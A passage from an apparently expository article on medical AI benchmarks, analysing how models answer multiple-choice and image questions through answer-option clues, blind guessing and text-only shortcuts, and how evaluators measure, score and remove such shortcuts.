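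GPT-5-mini still scored between 35.1% and 44.1% on all five versions that listed the correct option, including the one that moved it to last place, so the clues were mostly not about position. The wording or style of the correct option may reveal it. Models can also sometimes work out a likely question from the set of options, which requires some medical knowledge but none of the patient's evidence.

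With the question hidden, GPT-5-mini's ReAcc on MedQA fell to 1.9%. Cocchieri and colleagues take such falls as a sign that the shortcuts are fragile, but the "None" version makes this hard to judge. A model that sees three plausible diseases and no description of the patient has little reason to reject them all, and GPT-5-mini did so on only 3.5% of the questions. Its ReAcc therefore could not have exceeded 3.5%, however well its shortcuts worked under the other changes.

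### Replacing the correct answer with "none of the others"

Suhana Bedi and colleagues studied this kind of replacement in a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* paper. The technology news site The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes the method and results. The researchers started with 100 MedQA questions and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that this was now the only correct choice, 68 questions remained. All six models did worse on the changed questions.

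| Model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Net loss out of 68 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.2 | 26 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least accuracy, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Newer systems have superseded all six models, but the interpretation of the result still matters because other researchers have adopted the same answer substitution. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models mostly match familiar patterns. The argument is that a model reasoning from the patient's findings would notice that none of the remaining options fits.

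But the two versions of a question require different skills. A model only has to rank the correct option above the others when it is present, but when it is absent, the model also needs a standard for rejecting even the best remaining option. A student who knows the material could easily fail the second version too, especially if they have learned from past exams that "none of the above" is usually filler.

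The *ReMedQA* results support this objection. GPT-5-mini wrote the correct answer without seeing any options on 85.8% of questions, but was right on only 64.1% of the "None" versions. So on at least 21.7% of questions, it could produce the correct answer without seeing it and still failed to reject the wrong options. For MedGemma-4B, the figure is at least 64%. The models may also have found their written answers by pattern matching, but the fall in accuracy doesn't measure that.

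The wording of the replacement option also affects the score. When Guo and colleagues replaced the correct diagnosis in the JAMA cases with "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 chose that option in just over half of them. With the same patients and wrong diagnoses, it chose "I don't know" in 25% of cases and "I need assistance" in 20%. A score that halves when the wording changes is a poor measure of medical reasoning, although a model could reasonably treat "I don't know" differently from "None of the Above" because they mean different things.

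A model can also pass this test by favoring the "none" option, which is the correct answer to every changed question. Lasik and colleagues found that MediPhi, a small medical model, did better on Polish exam questions after the replacement. Its score on the final exam for medical graduates rose from 33.5% to 61.0%, while on the English version it fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. The researchers attribute the improvement to an excessive preference for "none" in Polish.

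A fairer test would mix in questions where "none" appears as an option but is wrong. This would show how often a model picks it regardless of the patient. Clinicians would also have to check the changed questions, since almost a third of Bedi's original 100 questions failed that check. Lasik and colleagues used text-matching rules to choose which questions to change, so some of their changed questions may still contain a defensible answer.

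### Restructured Polish exams

The "none" replacement was one of four changes that Lasik and colleagues made to Polish professional exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. Their collection has over 38,000 questions, and the changes cover 68% of them. All the original questions have five options.

Some of the original questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options. The researchers removed the combinations, so a model has to name every true statement. Other questions include options such as "answers C and D are correct". The researchers deleted these and asked for every correct option. In both cases, an answer counts only if the whole set is right. Finally, they turned questions that make sense without options into open questions.

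Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, did best of the 21 models tested. Its average score fell from 77.3% on the original questions to 47.0% on the changed ones, a drop of 28.5 points on the English exams and 31.0 on the Polish ones. These averages leave out the open questions. On the final exam for medical graduates, in Polish, its scores were:

| Change | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
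| Name every true statement | 84.0% | 62.8% |
| Name every correct option | 82.5% | 55.3% |
| Correct option replaced by "none" | 88.3% | 52.8% |

Blind guessing can explain only a small part of this. Under the know-or-guess formula, a score of 77.3% on five-option questions includes lucky guesses on 5.7% of all questions. Even if the new formats eliminated lucky guesses, the remaining 23 to 25 points would need another explanation.

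Elimination probably explains part of the drop. When the options are combinations of statements, a model that knows statement 2 is false can discard every combination that includes it, and may never need to judge the others. The new format removes that help, but it also sets a harder task. A model that judges each of four statements correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole set right only 66% of the time. The drop therefore reflects both lost clues and stricter marking, along with the difficulties of "none" questions described above.

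Memorised questions seem to be a weaker explanation. Lasik and colleagues tested six models for signs that they had seen the exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. They found limited evidence of this, and it was not consistently weaker for the newest exams. They tested for exposure to the questions, not to the answer keys.

### Written answers

Asking for a written answer removes the clues in the options, but a model can still use clues in the patient history or any memory of the original question. Someone also has to decide whether an answer such as "inflammatory muscle disease" is close enough to "dermatomyositis" to count as correct.

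The effect of answer options on scores depends on the model. In *ReMedQA*, the larger models usually did a little better with options than without, while the small ones did worse. Llama3-Med42-8B got 72.0% of written answers right but no more than 65.5% on any multiple-choice version. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that wrong options distract small models. The marking method may also have raised the written scores, because a model grader matched each written answer to one of the original options, and a vague answer can end up matched to the right one. Human checkers agreed with 95.5% of a sample of 300 matches, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

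On the Polish exams, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on open questions and 47.0% on the restructured multiple-choice questions. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, if its original score had depended mainly on clues in the options, removing the options should have lowered its score at least as much as rearranging them.

The 63.1% may be somewhat too high. The grader was another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When Lasik and colleagues compared it with medical experts on 743 answers from four other models, the grader accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220. A senior physician reviewed some of the disagreements and found that the grader relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the response.

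### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

When a test scores only accuracy, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. The classic penalty deducts a quarter point for each wrong answer on five-option questions, so a blind guess adds nothing to the expected score, but a guess with a better than 20% chance of being right still raises it. The five models in the Spanish exams answered every question, even though wrong answers lost marks. Answering everything would be sensible under the classic penalty, so the lack of blank answers isn't evidence that the models knew every answer.

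The larger the penalty for a wrong answer, the more likely an answer must be to be right before giving it makes sense. If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points means that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A one-point penalty sets this threshold at 50%, and a nine-point penalty sets it at 90%.

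*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), compared leading models with human experts on a radiology benchmark. The new version, RadLE 2.0 from Ashoka University in India, also asks a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and lets it answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. When a model answers with high confidence, it earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The 200 cases are worth up to 10 points each, for a maximum of 2,000.

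Two hypothetical models always state full confidence when they answer, so each gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first answers all 200 cases and gets 100 right, for a score of zero. The second answers 100 cases, gets 80 right and says "I don't know" to the rest, for a score of 800 − 200 = 600. The first has higher accuracy across all 200 cases, 50% against 40%, but half of its diagnoses are wrong, and a doctor can't tell which ones from its answers because it states full confidence in all of them.

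The scoring method also changed the ranking of the 16 real models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score of the models, with 758 points compared with 988.7 for human radiologists. According to the research team, several models would have scored much higher if they had left more cases unanswered. Open-weight and specialist medical models in particular attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

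Adding an "I don't know" option is not enough to stop a model from guessing. Guo and colleagues found that it could even increase the number of wrong answers models chose.

### What confidence can reveal about luck

If a model's stated confidence were accurate, it would help identify lucky answers. A blind guess among five options should come with about 20% confidence, so evaluators could check low-confidence correct answers first, for example by repeating the question with the options shuffled.

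In practice, a model's stated confidence is a weak signal of whether its answer is correct. *Assessment of the Ability of the ChatGPT-5 Model* reports that the model got 91 of 119 questions right on an endocrinology specialist exam, and that its stated confidence was significantly higher for correct answers. The test statistic implies that in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one had the higher confidence about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. This difference is too small to identify individual guesses. In RadLE 2.0, several of the top commercial models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

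A scoring rule can also make stated confidence less informative. If RadLE 2.0 scales gains and losses down equally at lower confidence levels, the highest expected score always comes from either full confidence or "I don't know". A model trained to maximise its score would then stop using the middle levels, which are the most likely to mark a partly informed guess.

Even accurate confidence scores would do little to expose shortcuts, because if a model has memorized the answer to a published quiz, high confidence in that answer would be accurate whether or not the model was given the photograph.

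## Testing models with the evidence withheld

A model that relies on a shortcut can give the same answer across repeated runs and shuffled options, and it may be very confident in that answer. A more direct test is to remove the evidence a question is meant to test and see whether the model still answers correctly.

### Running each case twice

The evaluator first runs every case complete, then runs it again with the same prompt and settings but without the decisive evidence, which for an image question is usually the image. The two results for each case go into a table. For 1,000 hypothetical questions with four options each, it might look like this:

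| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with the image** | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| **Wrong with the image** | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| **Total** | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The model got 400 questions right both with and without the image, and another 400 right only with it. It also got 50 right only without the image, perhaps by luck or because it misread the image when it had one.

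Some answers would change between runs even if the evaluator removed nothing, and running the complete cases a second time shows how many. If the model misses 5% of its previously correct answers on that repeat, a 7% loss without the image is only weak evidence that its answers depended on the image.

The evaluator can leave the image out or replace it with a blank one. *PSF-Med* (2026) replaced medical images with either a white square or random noise, and results from the two differed by no more than 2%. The choice of replacement therefore seems to matter little, although sending no image could have a different effect.

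Missing answers are a bigger problem. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 4,751 questions with and without images. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images and 38% with them, perhaps because the researchers limited each answer to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and the model used them up on reasoning. An empty answer is neither a wrong diagnosis nor a refusal, so the researchers compared accuracy only on questions where both runs produced an answer. For GPT-5.5 that left 805 questions, which are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

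### Leaving out the question or the options

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* used four versions of 286 image questions from specialist exams. Each version removes a different source of information:

- With only the options, a model can use nothing but clues in the answers themselves.
- With the question and options, it can also use the patient's history and the wording. The gap between this score and the full score is what the image adds.
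- With the image and options, it has to work without the history or the instructions.
- The complete version has everything.

One of the exam questions shows how much the answer options can reveal. It includes a head CT scan taken after an injury and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four of the statements describe an epidural hematoma, which is bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering. The fifth describes bleeding from the bridging veins, which causes a different kind of hematoma. A model with some knowledge of neurology can pick the statement that doesn't fit the others without the scan or even the question.

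Every model except one family of small Polish models lost more accuracy without the question than without the image. The researchers conclude that models use the text more than the image. However, removing the question also removes the instructions on whether to look for a true or a false statement, so a model can fail even if it reads the scan perfectly.

### Estimating the shortcut probability

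In the hypothetical table, 400 of the 800 correct answers survive without the image, so the raw shortcut probability is 50%. With four options, the correction for guessing lowers this to

(0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 33%

That is about 267 of the 800 correct answers.

This adjustment assumes that a model with no useful cue picks each option equally often, but many models don't. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small models scored 21.9% on four-option questions without images, below the 25% expected from chance, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI questions, found that medical models such as MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when the image was missing. Such a model gets nearly all the normal scans right and most of the abnormal ones wrong. If it also recognises normal scans when given the images,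 many of its correct answers will stay correct when the images are removed, even though it then has no information about any individual patient's diagnosis.

Blind accuracy is more informative when compared with the score from always giving the same answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that answering "No" to all of its chest X-ray questions would score 52.0%. A medical language model that can't take images scored 55.3%, so reading the questions gained it only about three points.

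Papers often publish only the two accuracies. If *A* is accuracy with the evidence and *B* is accuracy without it, the shortcut probability can be anywhere between these limits:

lowest: (*A* + *B* − 1) / *A*, or zero if that is negative

highest: *B* / *A*, or one if that is greater than one

The share of a model's correct answers that stay correct with text only is lowest when the two sets of correct answers overlap as little as possible, and highest when one set contains the other. If a model scores 62.63% with all inputs and 53.96% with text only, it must answer at least 62.63 + 53.96 − 100 = 16.59% of the questions correctly both times, which is 26% of its correct answers with all inputs. At most, 53.96/62.63 = 86% of those answers stay correct. The model could therefore need the image for anywhere from about one in seven to nearly three quarters of its correct answers.

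### How much accuracy remains

In March 2026, researchers reported how much of their accuracy leading models keep without images. They used "mirage" to mean a model answering as if it had received an image that nobody sent. They tested four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological, and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them.

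The figures below come from the published counts for three models on two of the benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM contains difficult medical questions with images, and MicroVQA contains questions about biological microscope images.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
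| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |

The researchers write that in every pairing of a model and a benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro's figures here don't quite fit, since images added 39.9 points to its image-free accuracy of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a separate set of runs.

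The share kept is also only an upper limit on the shortcut probability. For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, the two accuracies are consistent with a probability from 9% to 71%. The researchers also published a third figure, the model's accuracy with images on the 240 questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without them. GPT-5.1 got about 37 of these right, so about 604 of its 641 correct answers with images came from the other 802 questions. All 456 of its correct answers without images also came from those 802, so it answered at least 604 + 456 − 802 = 258 questions correctly both with and without images. That raises the lower limit to 40%, assuming that the two accuracies with images come from the same run.

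Pathology benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.0% with images and 53.5% without, while GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% and 46.9%. Random guessing would average 32.2%. But on the two sets of yes-no questions, where guessing would average 50%, GPT-5.4 scored 42.5% and 47.7% without images, so its advantage over guessing without images comes entirely from multiple-choice questions with more than two options.

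Zhang and colleagues also compared Patho-R1-7B, a pathology model, with the general model it was built from. On a small test set, the pathology training raised accuracy by 11.5 points with images and by 17.3 points without them. The training may have taught the model more about pathology, or about how pathology questions are written, without making it much better at reading slides. Accuracy still rose when models had the images, so Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that images are useless.

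The mirage researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with every X-ray removed. On a private test set, it beat the radiologists and all the leading vision-language models in the comparison. The original Qwen model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions.

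However, the model had been trained on questions from the same benchmark, so it could learn which findings tend to be correct answers. Its score shows that a model can beat a radiologist by using patterns in the questions, but not that the other models did so. Not every benchmark has this weakness; on *RadImageNet-VQA*, accuracy fell close to chance without images.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

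The mirage researchers also tested whether telling a model that the image is missing changes its score. In one version, they left the prompt unchanged, with its instruction to answer from the image. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and give its reason. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

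The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes there is an image. If so, the usual method of telling models to guess would underestimate how much a benchmark's questions reveal. For this reason, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* did not warn models that images were missing.

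The experiment shows that blind accuracy depends on the prompt, but not why, because the added instruction changed three things at once: it told the model that the image was missing, asked it to guess and asked for a reason. Any of these could have lowered the score. A better comparison would ask for a reason in both versions and change only the statement about the image. The researchers ran this comparison only on GPT-5.1, and since neither version included the image, the result doesn't show how the model answers when it has one.

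When tested without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher if the prompt named the benchmark. The model may have memorised some of the questions or recognised their style.

A clinician who finds a scan missing should usually ask for it. Many benchmark prompts require a single-letter answer, which leaves a model no proper way to ask. Ahmed and colleagues used a more neutral prompt and counted how often models pointed out that the image was missing. The table shows averages over their five models. The two accuracy columns cover only questions answered in both runs.

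| Benchmark | Gave an answer | Declined | No output | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 48% | 36% | 16% | 31% | 67% |
| PathVQA | 49% | 37% | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| ReXVQA | 75% | 13% | 12% | 61% | 74% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 80% | 3% | 17% | 41% | 43% |
| MicroVQA | 86% | 0% | 14% | 57% | 60% |

The models declined to answer more than a third of the time on VQA-RAD and PathVQA, which gave them no list of options, but rarely on the multiple-choice benchmarks. A list of options may encourage a model to pick one, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Images barely raised scores on MedXpertQA-MM, but the limit on answer length cut some answers short and may have lowered the scores with images.

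### Questions that should need the image

High blind accuracy isn't a problem if the text contains enough evidence for the diagnosis. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also the source of the dermatomyositis example, compared 1,141 clinical questions from JAMA with 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Clinicians then selected 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone, many of which just ask for the diagnosis. Each table cell shows accuracy with the image, then without it.

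| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |

Clinicians judged JAMA to be mostly solvable from text, so the small drops on that benchmark are not a sign of shortcuts. The last column is stronger evidence of them. GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right without the image, while random guessing would get about 35 (20%).

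GPT-4o, an older model, answered only 6 of these 175 questions (3.4%) correctly without the image. Gu and colleagues attribute this to frequent refusals but don't give a refusal rate. If its answers were no better than random guesses, six correct ones would mean that it answered about 30 questions and declined the rest. On JAMA, its accuracy fell by only one point without images, so it can't have declined many questions there that it was able to answer. Declining to answer without the image is fairly sensible, but a ranking by blind accuracy can't distinguish it from ignorance. The 3.4% also doesn't show that GPT-4o had no shortcut available, only that it rarely gave an answer.

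Gu and colleagues then looked for the source of the clues by replacing the wrong options with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.1% with one replacement, 29.2% with two, 24.3% with three and 20.0% with all four. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9% when all four were replaced, probably because the new options were easier to rule out.

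The fall to chance suggests that GPT-5 relied on the combination of options, not on the correct answer's name alone. It may still have memorised quiz items. When the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", a model could recognise a particular item only from its five options. Changing the set would prevent that, and would also remove any clue in how the wrong answers relate to the right one.

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* sorted its 286 questions in a similar way: 15 needed only the text, 131 needed both text and image, and 140 depended mainly on the image. It reports accuracy for the first two groups combined. Each cell again shows accuracy with the image, then without it.

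| Model | Text enough, or both needed (146) | Mainly the image (140) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 84.3% → 80.8% | 73.6% → 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 83.6% → 82.2% | 72.1% → 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.0% → 76.7% | 52.1% → 45.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.0% → 68.5% | 47.1% → 36.4% |

Reviewers judged that nearly all the questions in the combined group needed the image, yet GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning lost only 5 correct answers out of 123 when the image was missing. Either the reviewers overestimated how much the image mattered, or they missed clues in the text.

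On questions that depend mainly on the image, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's blind accuracy by 11.4 points but its full accuracy by only 1.4 points, or two questions. Reasoning apparently helped the model work out answers from the text more than it helped the model read images.

Even in this group, the shortcut probability is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 103 questions right with the image and 76 without it, so between 38% and 74% of the questions it got right with the image were also right without it. The researchers found little sign that models had memorised the exam, but they tested only one model from each family, and OpenAI's was the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

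When given the images, every model in the study also did worse on questions that depend mainly on the image than on the other questions. The researchers take this as a further sign that models rely on text. But the image questions may simply be harder, and human scores for each group would help show whether they are.

### Being able to use a shortcut and using it

The text and the image in a case often support the same diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a fever, a productive cough and crackling sounds over the right lung, and the X-ray shows a white patch in the same place. A doctor could diagnose pneumonia from either the text or the X-ray. A model that reads the X-ray correctly will probably still answer pneumonia when the X-ray is removed, and the paired test will count that answer as surviving the removal. Blind accuracy therefore shows that the text is enough to reach the diagnosis, but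 not that the model relied on the text when it also had the X-ray.

Research on language made this distinction before today's medical models existed. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers chose examples that a model could answer from one sentence alone, then edited the other sentence so that the right answer changed. Models that saw both sentences often gave the new right answer, so they were using the edited sentence even though they could have answered the original examples without it.

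Getting the same answer with and without the evidence does not prove that the model ignores the evidence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that an incomplete input is unlike what a model normally receives. The model may therefore behave unusually, and its answer may reveal little about how it handles complete cases.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of image use inside the models. They accept that a response alone can't show whether a model used the image, so they used labels as a proxy. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected when the image was missing. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from a model's internal activity while it had the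 image. To make the test harder, they used pairs of reworded questions about the same image. On VQA-RAD, the classifiers were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two kinds of response therefore differ somewhat inside the model even when the image is present. But the labels come from comparing runs with and without the image, so the classifiers can't prove that a mirage-like response ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage behaviour, one in which a model answers from the wording alone and another in which it builds a false image internally and answers from that. They base this on differences between benchmarks and leave a causal test to later work.

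A benchmark can contain shortcuts even if models fail without the image. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) found sentence pairs that a model couldn't solve from the second sentence alone, but could solve after seeing one more word, the last noun of the first sentence. In one set of examples, that word was "camera". In the training data, a first sentence ending in "camera" and a second sentence about a crying child usually contradicted each other, but neither clue alone was enough to predict the contradiction.

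A similar problem arises with the hospital markers that older X-ray classifiers relied on, because removing the image also removes the markers. To detect a model that uses them, an evaluator has to keep the image and change what it shows.

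## Removing or rewriting questions that can be answered without the evidence

When models score well without the images, a benchmark's makers can try to repair the questions. For example, a chest X-ray question might describe a 70-year-old smoker who has lost weight, with "primary lung cancer with spread to the lymph nodes" as the correct option and "pneumonia", "asthma" and "tuberculosis" as the wrong ones. A model could easily get this right without the X-ray. The makers could delete the question, or rewrite it so that the wrong options are as long and specific as the right one. If they are still building the benchmark, they could also balance the answers by adding X-rays of similar smokers who turned out to have something else.

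### Deleting what models answer blind

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, the study that measured how much accuracy leading models keep without images, proposed a deletion method called B-Clean. It has four steps:

1. Choose the models to compare, and run each one on the whole benchmark without images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Delete every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
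3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted questions, then delete whatever else it can answer.
4. Run the chosen models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

The researchers tried B-Clean with three models and skipped the optional step. B-Clean deleted about three quarters of each benchmark. The table shows each model's accuracy with images, before and after cleaning.

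| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks after cleaning, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The swap on MedXpertQA-MM means little, because the two models were about 8 questions apart before cleaning and about 10 apart afterwards. The swap on MMMU-Pro is more substantial because GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead, although Gemini 2.5 Pro now leads by only about five questions.

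B-Clean also deletes many questions by accident, since it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a five-option benchmark even if none of its questions could be answered from the text alone. Adding more models makes this worse, and with ten guessing at random, only about 11% of the questions would remain. An evaluator could avoid most of this by asking each model every question three times with the options shuffled, and deleting a question only if the same model is right all three times. With three models guessing at random, that rule would delete 2.4% of the questions.

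The accuracies after cleaning are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A model that ignored the images and repeated the answers it gave without them would score zero, because the cleaning removed every question it had answered correctly without images. GPT-5.1's score falls between these two figures, so it is little evidence that the model can read the remaining images. But the score may also be low because the remaining questions are unusually hard or have wrong answers in the key.

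A model that was not used to decide which questions to delete has an advantage on the cleaned set, because the set still contains questions that it can answer without the images. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing its score with the scores of models that were used. They present B-Clean as a way to compare a particular group of models, not as a measure of how well any of them reads images.

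### Rewriting the options

Deleting a question is wasteful when its only problem is a badly written option. *MedQA-MM* audited 7,706 questions from six datasets, including JAMA's clinical cases and the NEJM Image Challenge, and rewrote some of them. The researchers first gave different parts of each question to 13 configurations of open models, each a model in a particular mode, such as with or without extended reasoning.

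| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Random guessing | 22.13% |

The 13 open models in the detailed results average about 52% accuracy with the full input and 46% without the image. The headline averages are higher, possibly because they count some models' reasoning modes separately. By either set of averages, removing the image lowers accuracy by less than nine points. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, dropped about 12 points, from 73.3% to 61.6%.

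To find out which wording clues mattered, the researchers looked for questions where the form of the options could give away the answer. GPT-5.4 drafted the smallest edit that would remove the clue while keeping the correct answer. For example, it might spell out an abbreviation to make a wrong option longer. The researchers kept an edit only if the question still tested the same medical point and had one best answer. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on both versions of each question.

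| Clue | Edited questions | Average change in accuracy | GPT-5.4 | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points | −1.8 | −9.3 |
| Only the correct option has a phrase about location, direction or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 points | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| Wrong options contain words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points | −1.4 | −3.2 |

Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edits and found none that made a question invalid, though they had minor concerns about eight. They judged that 91 edits improved the question and 57 partly improved it.

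The figure for length probably overstates how much the original clue helped. Each edit had to make at least one wrong option five or more characters longer than the correct one, which reversed the clue instead of just removing it. The edit would therefore steer a model that favours long options towards a wrong answer. Models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. Extra length seems to make models more likely to choose an option, although the edits may also have made some of the options more convincing.

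These clues explain only a small part of the accuracy without images. The edits cover at most 508 of the 7,706 questions, so the losses in the table would lower the score on the whole collection by less than half a point. Many more questions have similar clues that the researchers didn't edit. But even if accuracy fell by 6.58 points on all the questions whose correct option is the longest, the overall score would fall by only about 1.4 points. Adding the question text to the options raised accuracy by 24 points. Most of the information models use is therefore in the question itself, and much of it may be legitimate clinical evidence.

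Models trained to look for patterns can infer more from the answer options. The researchers trained a small model to answer using only the options and the dataset's name. It scored 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, a set of diagnosis questions where guessing would score 20%. Making the options equally long would not remove all of these patterns.

Some clues are in the image and are harder to edit. In one question, a table in the image contained the correct option, "Dystrophic calcification", and a model cited the table in its explanation. In the audit, the researchers found 65 cases where text inside an image revealed or strongly suggested the answer, and judged only 15 directly editable. Removing arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 other cases barely lowered GPT-5.4's score but lowered the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's by 3.55 points.

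### When a filter selects for failure

The researchers also built a subset of 1,000 questions, keeping 22.6% of 4,432 candidates from three of the datasets. Its results look very different from those of the full collection:

- 26.59% with everything
- 28.47% with the image and options
- 12.33% with the options only
- 5.21% with the question and options

Random guessing on questions from these datasets would score between 20% and 26%, so 5.21% is much worse than chance. A model with no useful clues should score close to chance. The most likely explanation is that the researchers chose questions that the tested models, or similar ones, got wrong without the image.

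Suppose a model knows nothing about 1,000 five-option questions but has a fixed, arbitrary answer to each. About 200 of its answers will match the answer key. If an evaluator deletes those 200 questions, the model scores zero on the other 800, even though they are no harder to answer without the evidence than before. Another model that knows just as little but has different arbitrary answers would still score about 20% on those 800.

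*MedQA-MM* describes the selection only as "difficulty and visual-dependence scoring", along with checks for missing images and the removal or repair of shortcuts. It doesn't name the models that did the scoring or the models that produced the 5.21% text-only score, and it reports no text-only score for a model that wasn't used to select the questions. The researchers ran a newer model series, Qwen3.6, on the subset, but only with all the inputs. The low text-only score is therefore weak evidence that the shortcuts are gone.

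Testing a new model without images would help show whether the text still contains clues to the answers. If the model scored near chance, the text would probably no longer help, at least for that model. A much higher score would mean that clues remain. A score far below chance would mean that the text points models towards wrong answers, as when a history suggests a common disease but the image shows a rare one.

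Misleading text would also help explain why models did slightly better with only the image and options than when they also had the question text. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 300 wrong answers from three models and attributed 32 of them to the question text overriding the image. Medical experts agreed with 92% of its judgements on a sample of 100. The two scores differ by less than two points, though, and the researchers don't attribute the difference to a single cause.

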